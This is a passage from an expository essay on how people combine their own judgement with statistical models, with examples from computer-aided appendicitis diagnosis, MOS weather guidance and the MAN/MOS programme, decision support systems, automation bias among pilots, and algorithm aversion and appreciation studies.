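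The drop from 91.8% occurred partly because Bayes' rule needs the right starting frequencies, which depend on who comes to the hospital. A surgical ward sees patients whom other doctors have already judged to be seriously ill, while an emergency department sees everyone who walks in. At Whipps Cross Hospital in London, only about 6% of emergency patients with acute abdominal pain had appendicitis. If 6 of the 100 past patients in the worked example had appendicitis instead of 30, and 74 had non-specific pain, the same two signs would give a 47% probability of appendicitis instead of 86%. Hasman also mentions that doctors in different places interpreted the form's terms differently, which changes the frequencies of the signs.

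The early results probably also made the tools look better than they were. Liu and colleagues compared studies of many decision tools for abdominal pain using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags a patient who has the disease divided by the odds that it flags one who doesn't. The ratio was about eight times as high in studies that tested a tool where it was developed as in studies that tested it elsewhere. It was three times as high when the developers tested the tool themselves as when others did.

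Sutton's figures are good evidence against trusting the program over an experienced doctor, but they don't support his conclusion that it was useless, because he didn't test doctors who were using it. If the program's errors had been unrelated to the doctors', then at 59% accuracy it would have been right in about 21 of every 35 cases that the doctors got wrong. Their errors probably overlapped more than that, and a doctor would still have had to recognise the cases in which the program was right. But doctors and diagnostic tools may make different kinds of errors. In 13 studies pooled by Liu and colleagues, the tools gave 38% fewer false alarms about appendicitis than unaided doctors did, and may have missed more real cases.

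A program's usefulness also depends on which doctor is using it. CLRC, a machine-learning centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, and an Edinburgh hospital analysed 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. Simple Bayes was right in 74% of cases, against 76% for consultants, 65% for registrars and 61% for junior doctors. These results are hard to reconcile with Sutton's general verdict on Bayes' formula. A junior doctor on duty at night might have gained a lot from such a program, though a consultant would have gained little.

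### What made the doctors better

The computed diagnoses can't account for all of the improvement in the eight-centre trial, because the computer produced an output for only about 5,750 of the 12,662 patients in the test period, or 45%. Even if doctors had copied the program every time, and so raised their accuracy in those cases from the baseline 45.6% to 68.2%, accuracy across all patients would have risen by about 10 percentage points, roughly half of the rise that Adams and colleagues measured. They acknowledged that the whole package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly, and that it would be facile to credit the computer alone.

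In four of the hospitals, they tried to separate the effects of the form, the computer and the feedback. They divided 112 doctors into groups that received the form alone, the form with a computer, the form with feedback, or all three. Accuracy was 45.7% at baseline, 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. With all three, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The form plausibly caused the first rise, since it makes a doctor ask every question and commit to an answer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a paper checklist alone improved diagnostic decisions by 10%.

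People may also work more carefully because they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Adams and colleagues said that the staggered design in these four hospitals corrected for this effect, but it did so only partly. Doctors with the form alone were studied just as much as doctors with the form and the computer, so attention is unlikely to explain most of the 8-point difference between them. But the 11-point difference between baseline and the form alone could be due to the form, the attention or both, because no group received the attention without the form.

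The data from Whipps Cross are less favourable to the computer. Liu and colleagues analysed them as a randomised trial, which Wellwood and colleagues had published in 1992, with 40 doctors in four groups:

| | No tool | Form | Form and computer | Form, computer and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis cases the doctor identified | 28% | 42% | 48% | 46% |
| Patients admitted to hospital | 42.8% | 38.2% | 38.5% | 34.2% |

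The "no tool" group, however, appears to be the hospital's patients from before the system arrived. It has 1,610 patients and 689 admissions, and Adams and colleagues list 1,611 patients and 689 admissions for the baseline period at Whipps Cross. The other three groups add up to 3,583 patients, the same total Adams and colleagues give for the test period. If the "no tool" patients do predate the system, the large difference between the first two columns reflects another before-and-after comparison, and only the last three columns compare doctors working under similar conditions.

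Among those three, adding the computer to the form made no clear difference. Doctors identified 39 of 92 appendicitis cases with the form and 35 of 73 with the form and the computer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Admissions were lower in the group whose doctors also attended monthly feedback meetings, but that group had only 8 doctors. This was also a weak test of the computed diagnosis, because doctors in the computer groups had the output before making their own diagnosis in only 39% of cases.

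De Dombal's group then tested whether the computer could train doctors. *Can computer aided teaching packages improve clinical care* (de Dombal, Dallos and McAdam, 1991) compared three kinds of help at Whipps Cross and at Airedale Hospital in Yorkshire, using records of 12,506 patients. Doctors did better with the form and live computer advice than with the form alone, and those who had the form and a computer-based teaching package did at least as well as those with live advice. The group could reasonably count this as a success for the computer, but it also means a doctor might get most of the benefit without seeing a computed diagnosis for the patient he is treating.

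On this evidence, Sutton was probably right about the form and the feedback but too dismissive of the computer's output. The output seems to have added some benefit in the four-hospital comparison, but less than the headline figures suggest. The practical choice also depends on cost. Liu and colleagues estimated that, under their assumptions, a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer.

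Few hospitals kept the system. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it on trial in 1987, and only two were still using it routinely after 12 months. Consultants didn't support it, junior doctors disliked it, and there were too few clerical staff. Liu and colleagues describe one hospital where use fell from 64% of cases to 10% as interest waned.

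Hasman blames the five minutes each case took, which was too long for a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day. He also doubts that doctors felt they needed the advice. In a later study of a different system, for treating fractures, emergency doctors said they were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses before consulting it, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct.

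## Weather forecasters and statistical guidance in the 1970s

Weather forecasters get the quick feedback that most doctors lacked. In the 1970s the US National Weather Service also had two probabilities of rain for the same places and days. One came from a formula and the other from a forecaster who had seen the formula's figure, so the service's staff could score both for accuracy.

*50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory* (Glahn, 2022) describes an earlier study of rainfall forecasts in Los Angeles, published in 1950 by the forecaster Jack Thompson. The official forecasters had a statistical method's prediction, and sometimes newer data as well. The method alone still scored slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance.

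### How Model Output Statistics worked

A physical weather model computes how pressure, wind, temperature and moisture will change across a grid. The Weather Service's main model around 1970 had a lowest layer about 500 metres deep and gave results only every 12 hours, so it was a poor guide to whether Boise would get rain the next afternoon. Model Output Statistics (MOS) used regression to turn the model's output into local forecasts.

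Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, explains the procedure. Developers collected the model's past forecasts along with the weather that followed at each station, coding a wet period as 1 and a dry one as 0. A program then searched for the predictor that reduced the squared error most, added the one that helped most in combination with it, and continued until further predictors added too little. The result was a weighted sum:

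*Y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*X*ₖ

In the original rain equations, each *X* was also 1 or 0, depending on whether a quantity in the model's forecast passed a cut-off. For example, with invented weights, an equation might start at 5%, add 35 percentage points if the model forecasts humidity above 75%, and add 20 if it forecasts any rain. If both conditions hold, the probability of rain is 60%. A weighted sum can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so the equations could give impossible probabilities.

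Developers fitted the equations to the model's own forecasts, so the equations corrected for its habitual errors. If the model was usually too moist, the equations gave high humidity a smaller weight. But the correction failed when somebody changed the model. Glahn recalls that a revision in 1969 made the model too dry over the eastern United States, and that his team had to remove the model's predictors from the rain equations.

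On 1 January 1972, MOS rain probabilities for the contiguous United States replaced a map the Center's forecasters had prepared by hand. In a year-long test, MOS had outperformed those forecasters and done about as well as local forecasters, except in the earliest forecast period. Local offices continued to issue the public forecast, with MOS as guidance.

### The dispute over the forecaster's job

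The guidance improved quickly. *The MAN/MOS Program* (MacDonald, 1977) compared it in the western states with climatology, which means forecasting each place's long-run frequency of rain every day. In the early 1970s the statistical guidance had a Brier score about 17% better than climatology, and by the winter of 1974-75 it was more than 25% better. The forecasters, who could see the guidance, stayed about 25% better than climatology throughout. They had gained almost nothing from much better guidance, and their improvement on it was now negligible.

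Some managers concluded that forecasters should concentrate on storm warnings and the first 12 hours, and pass on the MOS figures for later periods unchanged. This was a reasonable proposal given those scores, and Meehl's followers would have proposed the same.

Leonard Snellman, who headed the Scientific Services Division of the Weather Service's Western Region, thought that relying on computer guidance would ruin the profession. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977), he described forecasters who came to work, put the guidance into words and went home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because the practice was spreading slowly. He blamed the incentives, since forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticised if they were wrong but seldom praised if they were right.

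Managers expected forecasters to step in when the weather turned dangerous. Snellman compared this to asking an athlete to play in a crucial game without ever practising. Automation researchers later studied how people in other jobs lose skills from lack of practice.

In *Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970's* (1969), Snellman credited computers with dramatically improving forecasts. He also expected local forecasters to move gradually from evaluating the national centre's predictions to accepting them and adapting them to local needs. Eight years later, he warned about a similar change.

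Snellman had only weak evidence that skill was already declining. The national centre's surface charts had stopped improving after 1969, and Chicago's forecasts had got slightly worse for six years before recovering. He admitted that the charts might have stopped improving because the models had, and that he would need more information to be confident about Chicago. But he believed forecasters could beat MOS if they tried, and his division could test that.

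### Right direction, too far

MacDonald, who worked in Snellman's division, began with forecasts from the winter of 1974-75. He wanted to know whether forecasters who changed the MOS probability were moving it in the right direction. He used a method called progressive truncation, rescoring the forecasts as if a rule had limited how far anyone could depart from MOS.

In his example, the MOS probability of rain is 80% and the forecaster's is 20%, a departure of 60 points. If the rule allows 60 points or more, the forecast stands. If it allows 50, MacDonald scores the forecast as 30%, the closest the forecaster could have come to 20%. Tighter limits pull it further towards MOS:

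| Departure allowed | Forecast scored as | Brier score if dry | Brier score if it rains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50 points | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 20 points | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0 points | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

One forecast can't show which limit is best, so MacDonald applied each limit to all the forecasts and compared the resulting average score with the score for MOS. If the forecasters' changes had been random, the scores would have kept improving as the limit tightened to zero, whereas any limit would have made the scores worse if the forecasters had judged the size of their changes well.

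Without a limit on how far they could move the MOS probability, the forecasters were only very slightly better than MOS. A limit of 20 points would have made them substantially better, but tighter limits would have reduced that advantage. On average, they moved the probability in the right direction but too far.

A forecaster can change the MOS figure in the right direction and still make the expected Brier score worse. Suppose MOS gives a 50% chance of rain when the true chance is 65%. The forecaster sees that MOS is too low and says 90%. The avoidable part of the expected score is the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, which is 0.0225 for MOS and 0.0625 for her. If a rule had limited her to 70%, her figure would have been 0.0025. In general, a change improves the expected score only if it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as the error in the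 original forecast. Here, any forecast between 50% and 80% would have had a better expected score than MOS.

The best limit was 20 or 30 points for the first 12 hours of the forecast, 10 or 20 for the next 12, and 10 for the 12 after that. The division summed this up as the "30-20-10 rule". The pattern makes sense if forecasters' extra knowledge came mostly from satellite pictures and recent observations, which are less useful for predicting tomorrow night's weather than this afternoon's.

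It would have helped forecasters to know in advance when MOS was likely to be wrong. *Map types as aid in using MOS PoPs in western United States* (1976) examined whether they could tell from the general pattern on the weather map when to give MOS more or less weight. With two exceptions, they couldn't, so they had to judge each case for themselves.

### The MAN/MOS programme

On 1 December 1975 the Western Region started a programme to improve its forecasters' rain probabilities. All nine of its forecast offices took part, from Seattle to Phoenix. The region scored each office's probabilities for two stations, one in the office's own city and one with a different kind of weather. Each office issued these forecasts twice a day, each time for three 12-hour periods.

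The division advised forecasters to start from the MOS figure, rather than treat it as one piece of evidence among many, as they had tended to do. They were to depart from it significantly only for very good reasons, and to "cozy-up" to it when unsure. Staff also taught them where MOS was weak. For instance, if the physical model had started from a faulty picture of the current weather, the MOS probability would be wrong too, and a forecaster who spotted the fault could correct it.

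Every week the division ranked the offices by how much their Brier scores improved on those of MOS. Ranking them by raw score would have been unfair, because an office in a desert can score well by forecasting no rain every day. Each office also received a weekly list of its forecasts and the MOS forecasts, with the outcome and both errors beside them.

The improvements over MOS were as follows:

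| Forecast period | Winter 1975-76 | Warm season 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| 12 to 24 hours | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| 24 to 36 hours | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| All periods | 11.9% | 7.1% |
| Number of forecasts | 12,833 | 20,229 |

Every office beat MOS in every period of both seasons. In winter, San Francisco improved on MOS the most, by 22.6%, and Great Falls, Montana, improved on it the least, by 7.8%. Snellman credited San Francisco's success partly to satellite film loops, which its forecasters could watch at any time.

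MOS was still about 25% better than climatology that winter, but the forecasters had improved to nearly 34%. When MacDonald repeated the truncation study, every limit made the forecasters' scores worse across the three periods together, and tighter limits made them worse still. The large departures that had hurt their scores a year earlier now improved them. Only in the third period would a limit still have helped slightly.

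The new curve is the best evidence that forecasters had learned to use MOS better, because it shows that the size of their changes now matched what they knew. The higher average alone could mean only that they were making more changes in the right direction. MacDonald's colleagues at first thought it unwise to exceed the limits of the 30-20-10 rule, but they soon saw that some situations called for drastic departures, so the improvement did not come from obeying the rule. Better satellite pictures could also have justified bolder changes, so the curve doesn't prove that the advice caused the improvement.

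### Why the forecasters improved

All nine offices joined the programme at once, so there was no control group. The advice, training, ranking and feedback also arrived together. Any one of them could have produced most of the gain, and so could the forecasters' knowledge that headquarters was watching, as in the abdominal pain trials. Comparison with MOS provides a partial check, because an easy winter for forecasting should have helped MOS too, but it can't rule out the effects of other changes in the offices. Some of the earlier winters' figures also came from a larger set of stations.

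The people running the programme wanted the forecasters to beat the statistical guidance. According to an editorial note on Snellman's paper, the region was using the data to promote the importance of people in forecasting. The Brier score left them little room to favour the forecasters, because a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting probabilities she doesn't believe. But they chose what to measure and how to explain the results.

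Forecasters also had newer information, because they issued their forecasts about nine hours after the observations used to start the physical model. The public benefits from a better forecast whatever the reason, but some of the first-period gain may reflect fresher data more than skill in weighing it. Running the formula later might have captured part of that gain.

Even so, the forecasters saw a good formula's answer and improved on it, which the people in the psychologists' studies had mostly failed to do. This is only half of complementarity, because nobody scored the same forecasters without MOS, but it is the harder half. Arkes's baseball experts had a rule that was right 70% of the time and did worse than the rule. They had only one sitting to learn how far to trust it, and they had to choose between two names, so they couldn't make a small adjustment. The western forecasters had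 months of feedback and gave probabilities, which they could adjust slightly.

The gain persisted for at least another season, though it may have been shrinking. MacDonald's sample printout of the weekly ranking, which covers October 1976 to January 1977, shows an improvement of 8.4% across 12,852 forecasts. In the third period, Reno did worse than MOS. The previous winter's figure covers different months, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

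### Aviation forecasts and the usual score

Seven of the nine offices also volunteered for a test of airport forecasts between March and December 1976. They forecast visibility and the ceiling (the height of the cloud base) in five categories. The ceiling categories ranged from 100 feet or less to 2,000 feet or more. Pilots need to know about low ceilings, but the ceiling was in the highest category about 90% of the time.

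By the usual measures, forecasters and MOS were practically tied. On the Weather Service's official score for ceilings, the forecasters were about 1% better. They had the right category 89.57% of the time, against 89.58% for MOS. Forecasting the highest category every time would have been no use to pilots, but it would have been right 90.37% of the time, more often than either.

When the ceiling was low, however, forecasters did much better than MOS. The ceiling was below 1,000 feet on 1,382 of the occasions scored, and forecasters named the right category on 28% of them, against 11% for MOS. On the 254 occasions when it was 100 feet or lower, MOS forecast the highest category 155 times, a potentially lethal mistake that forecasters made 46 times.

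Forecasters predicted the three low categories more often than MOS did, and these predictions were just as accurate. MacDonald's tables show that the forecasters made 1,227 such predictions and MOS made 488, and that both had exactly the right category 32% of the time.

A manager who looked only at the official score would have concluded that forecasters added almost nothing. This illustrates Recht's point that the choice of measure decides whether people or formulas win. The forecasters beat the formula in aviation forecasts, but this is weaker evidence about how people use a model, because MacDonald thought the aviation guidance was too poor to have helped them.

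### The margin since the 1970s

*National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, by Cooley, Zbar and colleagues, covered the whole country from April 1973 to March 1978. Local forecasters still improved on the guidance for both temperature and rain, but their margin generally shrank, despite the western results.

By 2003, forecasters no longer outperformed MOS on some routine forecasts. Between July and early November of that year, a consensus of several MOS forecasts had a Brier score for rain of 0.090, where lower is better, against 0.094 for the Weather Service's forecasters. The consensus was also slightly more accurate on temperature. Forecasters kept a clearer advantage in heavy rain. Over about two decades, the national centre's forecasters improved on two American models by 20% to 40% when predicting at least an inch of rain in a day, and on the leading European model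 by 5% to 15%. These heavy-rain comparisons used raw model output, without the kind of statistical correction that MOS supplies.

A 2004 forum of the American Meteorological Society considered what was left for forecasters to do. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, a summary of the forum by Stuart, Market and colleagues, argued that average scores for temperature and rain probably hide what people contribute, and that evaluators should concentrate on high-impact weather. The 1976 aviation results support this argument. One proposal was for forecasters to work like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and intervene at critical moments. Snellman's comparison with the unpractised athlete is an objection to this arrangement, and the forum doesn't seem to have answered it. Many participants also expected forecasters to become communicators, a change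 Snellman had listed as a symptom of the disease he described.

Australia's Bureau of Meteorology routinely compares its meteorologists' edited forecasts with the automated ones. Loveday, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations*, describe dashboards that show where the edits improve on the automated forecast and where they don't. As staff came to trust the automated forecasts, they edited them less. Accuracy improved in many situations, and meteorologists had more time to help people make decisions.

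The dashboards also revealed that the automated wind forecasts and the meteorologists were predicting different things. The automated forecasts predicted a middle value for the wind at a given moment, while meteorologists predicted something closer to the hour's peak, which they needed for warnings. Neither was wrong, because the Bureau had never properly defined what it was forecasting. Once it did, its scientists fitted a simple equation that predicted the peak from the wind on the hour. In a test on past cases, the equation beat both the old automated forecasts and the meteorologists' own. This is consistent with Dawes's view, since the experts knew what to forecast and a formula did the arithmetic.

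AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving the physical equations, now give forecasters another kind of guidance. WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls the 2025 hurricane season the models' coming of age, and *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that hurricane forecasters increasingly use AI. Forecasters also help to decide whether such models are ready. Since September 2025, they have compared a German model's output with that of established models in their daily work, which its developers regard as essential before full deployment (*AICON*, 2026).

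Recent evidence from hurricanes suggests that forecasters still know things that formulas don't capture. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to use 13 standard measurements of a storm and its surroundings to predict how its winds would change over 24 hours. For storms in 2022 and 2023, the average error was 9.89 knots. Adding the text of the discussions that the US National Hurricane Center publishes with its forecasts reduced the error by 10%, to 8.90 knots.

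Some of that 10% may not come from the forecasters' own insight. They published their discussions at least three hours after the measurements, and they had read other models' forecasts before writing. A network that learns from their text could be drawing on their judgement, newer observations or the other models' forecasts.

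## How people over-rely on models or ignore them

Unlike the western forecasters, most people who work with a model don't get a weekly record of the model's errors and their own. From the 1970s to the 2010s, researchers found that people relied on models too little or too much. Managers ignored models that might have helped them, and pilots shut down engines because a computer falsely reported a fire.

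### Managers and their models

In *Models and Managers* (1970), John Little, who built marketing models at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that managers "practically never use" the models that management scientists build. He blamed much of this on the models. In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), he recalled that many left out the things a manager could control, and that managers who couldn't follow a model went back to very simple ideas of their own. He wanted models that managers could understand and adjust, that rarely gave absurd answers, and that covered everything important. If nobody had measured an important factor, such as how sales respond to advertising, the manager should supply an estimate.

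Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* treats a 1966 experiment as the field's turning point. In it, Michael Scott Morton had marketing and production managers use an interactive computer model to plan the production of laundry equipment. He and a colleague introduced the term "decision support system" in 1971, and business schools taught the subject from the textbook he published with Peter Keen in 1978.

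In *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, Scott Morton (1978) let computers take over decisions whose rules someone could write down in advance, such as routine credit checks. For decisions that were too ambiguous to automate but that managers' intuition alone didn't handle as well as it could, he argued that computers should support managers, because the two together did better than either alone. He imagined a chess player whose computer suggested openings from great past games and calculated the endgame, leaving the middle of the game mostly to the player. No program could then seriously challenge a good player, but computers have since overtaken people at chess, so a decision that needs a person today may not always need one.

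Scott Morton's claim was almost certain to be true of some of these systems, because their models couldn't run without people's estimates. CALLPLAN, for example, planned how often a salesman should visit each customer. The salesman and his manager estimated how much each customer would buy at different numbers of visits, and the program found the schedule with the highest expected sales or profit in the time available.

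*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Model Based Salesman's Planning System* (Fudge and Lodish, 1977) tested CALLPLAN at United Airlines. Local managers matched 20 salesmen into ten pairs, and one man in each pair was chosen at random to use the model. After six months, the users' sales averaged 8.1% higher than their partners'. The partners also knew they were in an experiment and had made sales estimates by hand, so the gain probably didn't come from being watched or from thinking harder about customers. The abdominal pain trials mostly lacked such a check. With only ten pairs, though, the CALLPLAN result is compatible with a true gain of anything from under 1% to about 16%.

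Laboratory results were less consistent. The 96 participants in McIntyre's *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models* (1982) generally made better and more profitable decisions with a model. *Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models* (Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin, 1979) found that a model could also make decisions worse, because managers estimated badly outside the range they knew. For example, a manager who has always spent between $1 million and $1.5 million on advertising has to guess the effect of spending $3 million. If he guesses too high, the model may recommend spending that much.

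As late as 1988, Sharda, Barr and McDonnell's *Decision Support System Effectiveness* called the value of decision support systems "unproven". In their test, teams of business students played a management game for eight weeks, and the teams with a system made better decisions. However, those teams all came from one class and the teams without a system from another, so differences between the classes may explain part of the result.

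Marshall Fisher, another model builder, told Little that most of his failures came from giving managers sophisticated models whose workings they couldn't see. Such models worked well when they ran without a manager, such as when scheduling deliveries overnight. By 2004 more managers than ever were using models, but many didn't know it. Companies that sold supermarket data used models to estimate how much a promotion raised sales. Managers called these estimates "data", so they were unlikely to ask how far to trust them.

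### The jobs that automation leaves

In automated factories and aircraft, the computer ran the process and people watched it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this leaves people with the work they are least prepared to do. Designers automate whatever they can, and operators have to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. Experienced operators move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot and have to correct themselves. After a long period of watching the automated system, experienced operators may perform like novices, and they have to take over when something is wrong and the plant needs unusual skill. Snellman had made the same point about forecasters when he compared them to an athlete out of practice. Operators also need to know what the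 plant has been doing. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", because he has no obvious standard for checking it.

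That last step applies only to an operator who knows no more than the computer. The western forecasters often knew more than MOS, but they still needed practice, so Bainbridge's argument about skill applies to them too. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or train on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice.

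### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse." Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both. After its navigation system malfunctioned, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground without the crew intervening. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automatic controllers. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

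False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. In 100,000 hours, it catches 99 of the 100 faults and sounds falsely 999 times. An operator who hears about ten false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore them, even though the alarm rarely misses a fault. Parasuraman and Riley attributed this to design, because people often set alarms without considering how rare the fault is. They used the term "abuse" for automating a job without regard to the effect on the people who do it, a practice Bainbridge had also criticized.

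### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran experiments on misuse, which they called "automation bias". They distinguished two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't report it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

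Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid. The details are in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. In a little over an hour, 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid wasn't. It was right about 88 events, silent about six and wrong about six. These are the average results per student:

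| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 with no prompt | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 3.9 wrong prompts followed | No prompts to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't report, while students without it missed 3%. They also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. They probably looked at the gauges less, because the joystick needed constant attention and the aid usually made looking unnecessary. This is a likelier explanation than overestimating the aid, since on average they thought it reported 81% of events when it reported 94%.

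Across all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided students. The published abstract states that the unaided students did better, but that is true only of the 12 events the aid missed. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it got right and about 6 fewer on the other 12. This is augmentation, with barely any complementarity. A student who obeyed every prompt and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, and the aided students hardly improved on that, even though their gauges were perfectly accurate.

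By these figures, such an aid does more harm than good if an error on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error on one of the others. That could easily be true in a cockpit, where an aid may be most likely to fail in unusual and dangerous situations.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the computer displayed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Some may have thought they had other evidence, because Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. In a study by other researchers,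 75% of crews with automated checklists shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper ones.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were as likely to make both kinds of error as people working alone. Training on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because a trained person can check a prompt but has no reason to look when the aid is silent. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but the pilots' performance didn't change significantly. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

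People also over-rely on automated systems outside aviation. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed 118 experiments on how people deal with such systems. In one, people with good writing skills missed spelling errors when they used a spellchecker. In another, professional mammogram readers missed cancers that detection software had failed to mark.

### How much weight people give to advice

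When people estimate a number, psychologists who study advice-taking measure how far they move towards a model's answer with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a woman estimates that 60,000 passengers will use an airport next month. An algorithm predicts 80,000, and she changes her estimate to 65,000. She has moved 5,000 of the 20,000 between her first estimate and the prediction, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she copied it. Researchers can't compute a weight when the advice matches the first estimate. They also have to make people write down a first estimate, and a doctor or forecaster who sees the model's output at the start may never form one.

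The weight measures reliance, and the best weight depends on how accurate the two sources are. Suppose her errors and the algorithm's are unrelated and each average out to zero. If *P* is her average squared error, *M* is the algorithm's and *w* is the weight, her final estimate has an expected squared error of (1 − *w*)²*P* + *w*²*M*. This is lowest when *w* = *P*/(*P* + *M*). If her errors are typically twice as large as the algorithm's, *P* is 4 when *M* is 1, and the best weight is 0.8:

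| Weight of advice | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Here, splitting the difference gives augmentation without complementarity. The algorithm's advice is harder to improve on when her errors are similar to the algorithm's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice would be 1, and she could do no better than copy the algorithm.

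### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people will reject an algorithm that predicts better than they do, a behaviour the researchers called algorithm aversion. Participants forecast airline passenger numbers or the success of MBA graduates, and chose whether to use their own predictions or an algorithm's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes tended to choose their own, even though the algorithm's had been consistently more accurate. Participants who hadn't seen it perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts.

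In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, an effect they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants estimated a person's weight by eye, or predicted how popular a song would be or how attractive someone would seem.

The two sets of experiments differed in several ways:

| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
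|---|---|---|
| The participant's decision | Who makes the forecasts | How far to follow advice |
| The alternative to the algorithm | The participant's own forecasts | Other people's advice |
| Had participants seen the algorithm's errors? | Yes, where they rejected it | No |

These findings are compatible. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and a person's advice a weight of 0.3 shows algorithm appreciation, but she might still refuse to let the algorithm do the whole job. If the best weight for the algorithm's advice is 0.8, she is also under-relying on it.

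Whether people prefer an algorithm seems to depend on whether the alternative is another person or themselves. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task, people preferred the algorithm to another person, but overconfidence could still lead them to prefer themselves to the algorithm. Seeing errors also matters. Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment in which people had no general preference for human advice, but bad advice reduced their use of the algorithm more than their use of a human adviser.

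Errors can't be the whole explanation, because people resisted a medical AI even when researchers told them it was more accurate than a doctor. Those who felt most unique resisted most, apparently because they expected the AI to overlook whatever was unusual about them, like the broken leg missing from the table in Meehl's example.

Chugunova and Sele suggest that people will take an algorithm's advice, and sometimes too much of it, as long as they keep the final decision. The resistance to medical AI disappeared when it supported a doctor instead of replacing one. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chugunova and Sele's explanation plausibly reconciles much of the evidence, but they acknowledge that it rests on few studies. In one exception, people choosing investments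 kept the final decision but still gave a statistical forecast less weight than human advice.

Experts discount algorithms' advice more than novices do, as the baseball experts did in the study by Arkes and colleagues. They may do so because they have knowledge that the algorithm lacks, because they are overconfident, or because they want to protect their reputations. Observers thought doctors were less qualified if they left decisions to a computer aid, but not if they consulted colleagues. However, a doctor who followed an aid's bad recommendation received less blame.

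People sometimes keep relying on a model after seeing it make mistakes. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people identified distorted pictures of everyday things such as cats and clocks, and saw the right answer after each one. For three-quarters of the 256 pictures, they could also see an AI classifier's answer and its confidence. They did better with the classifier than without it, even when it was less accurate than they were. Their scores came close to what they would have achieved if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the classifier.

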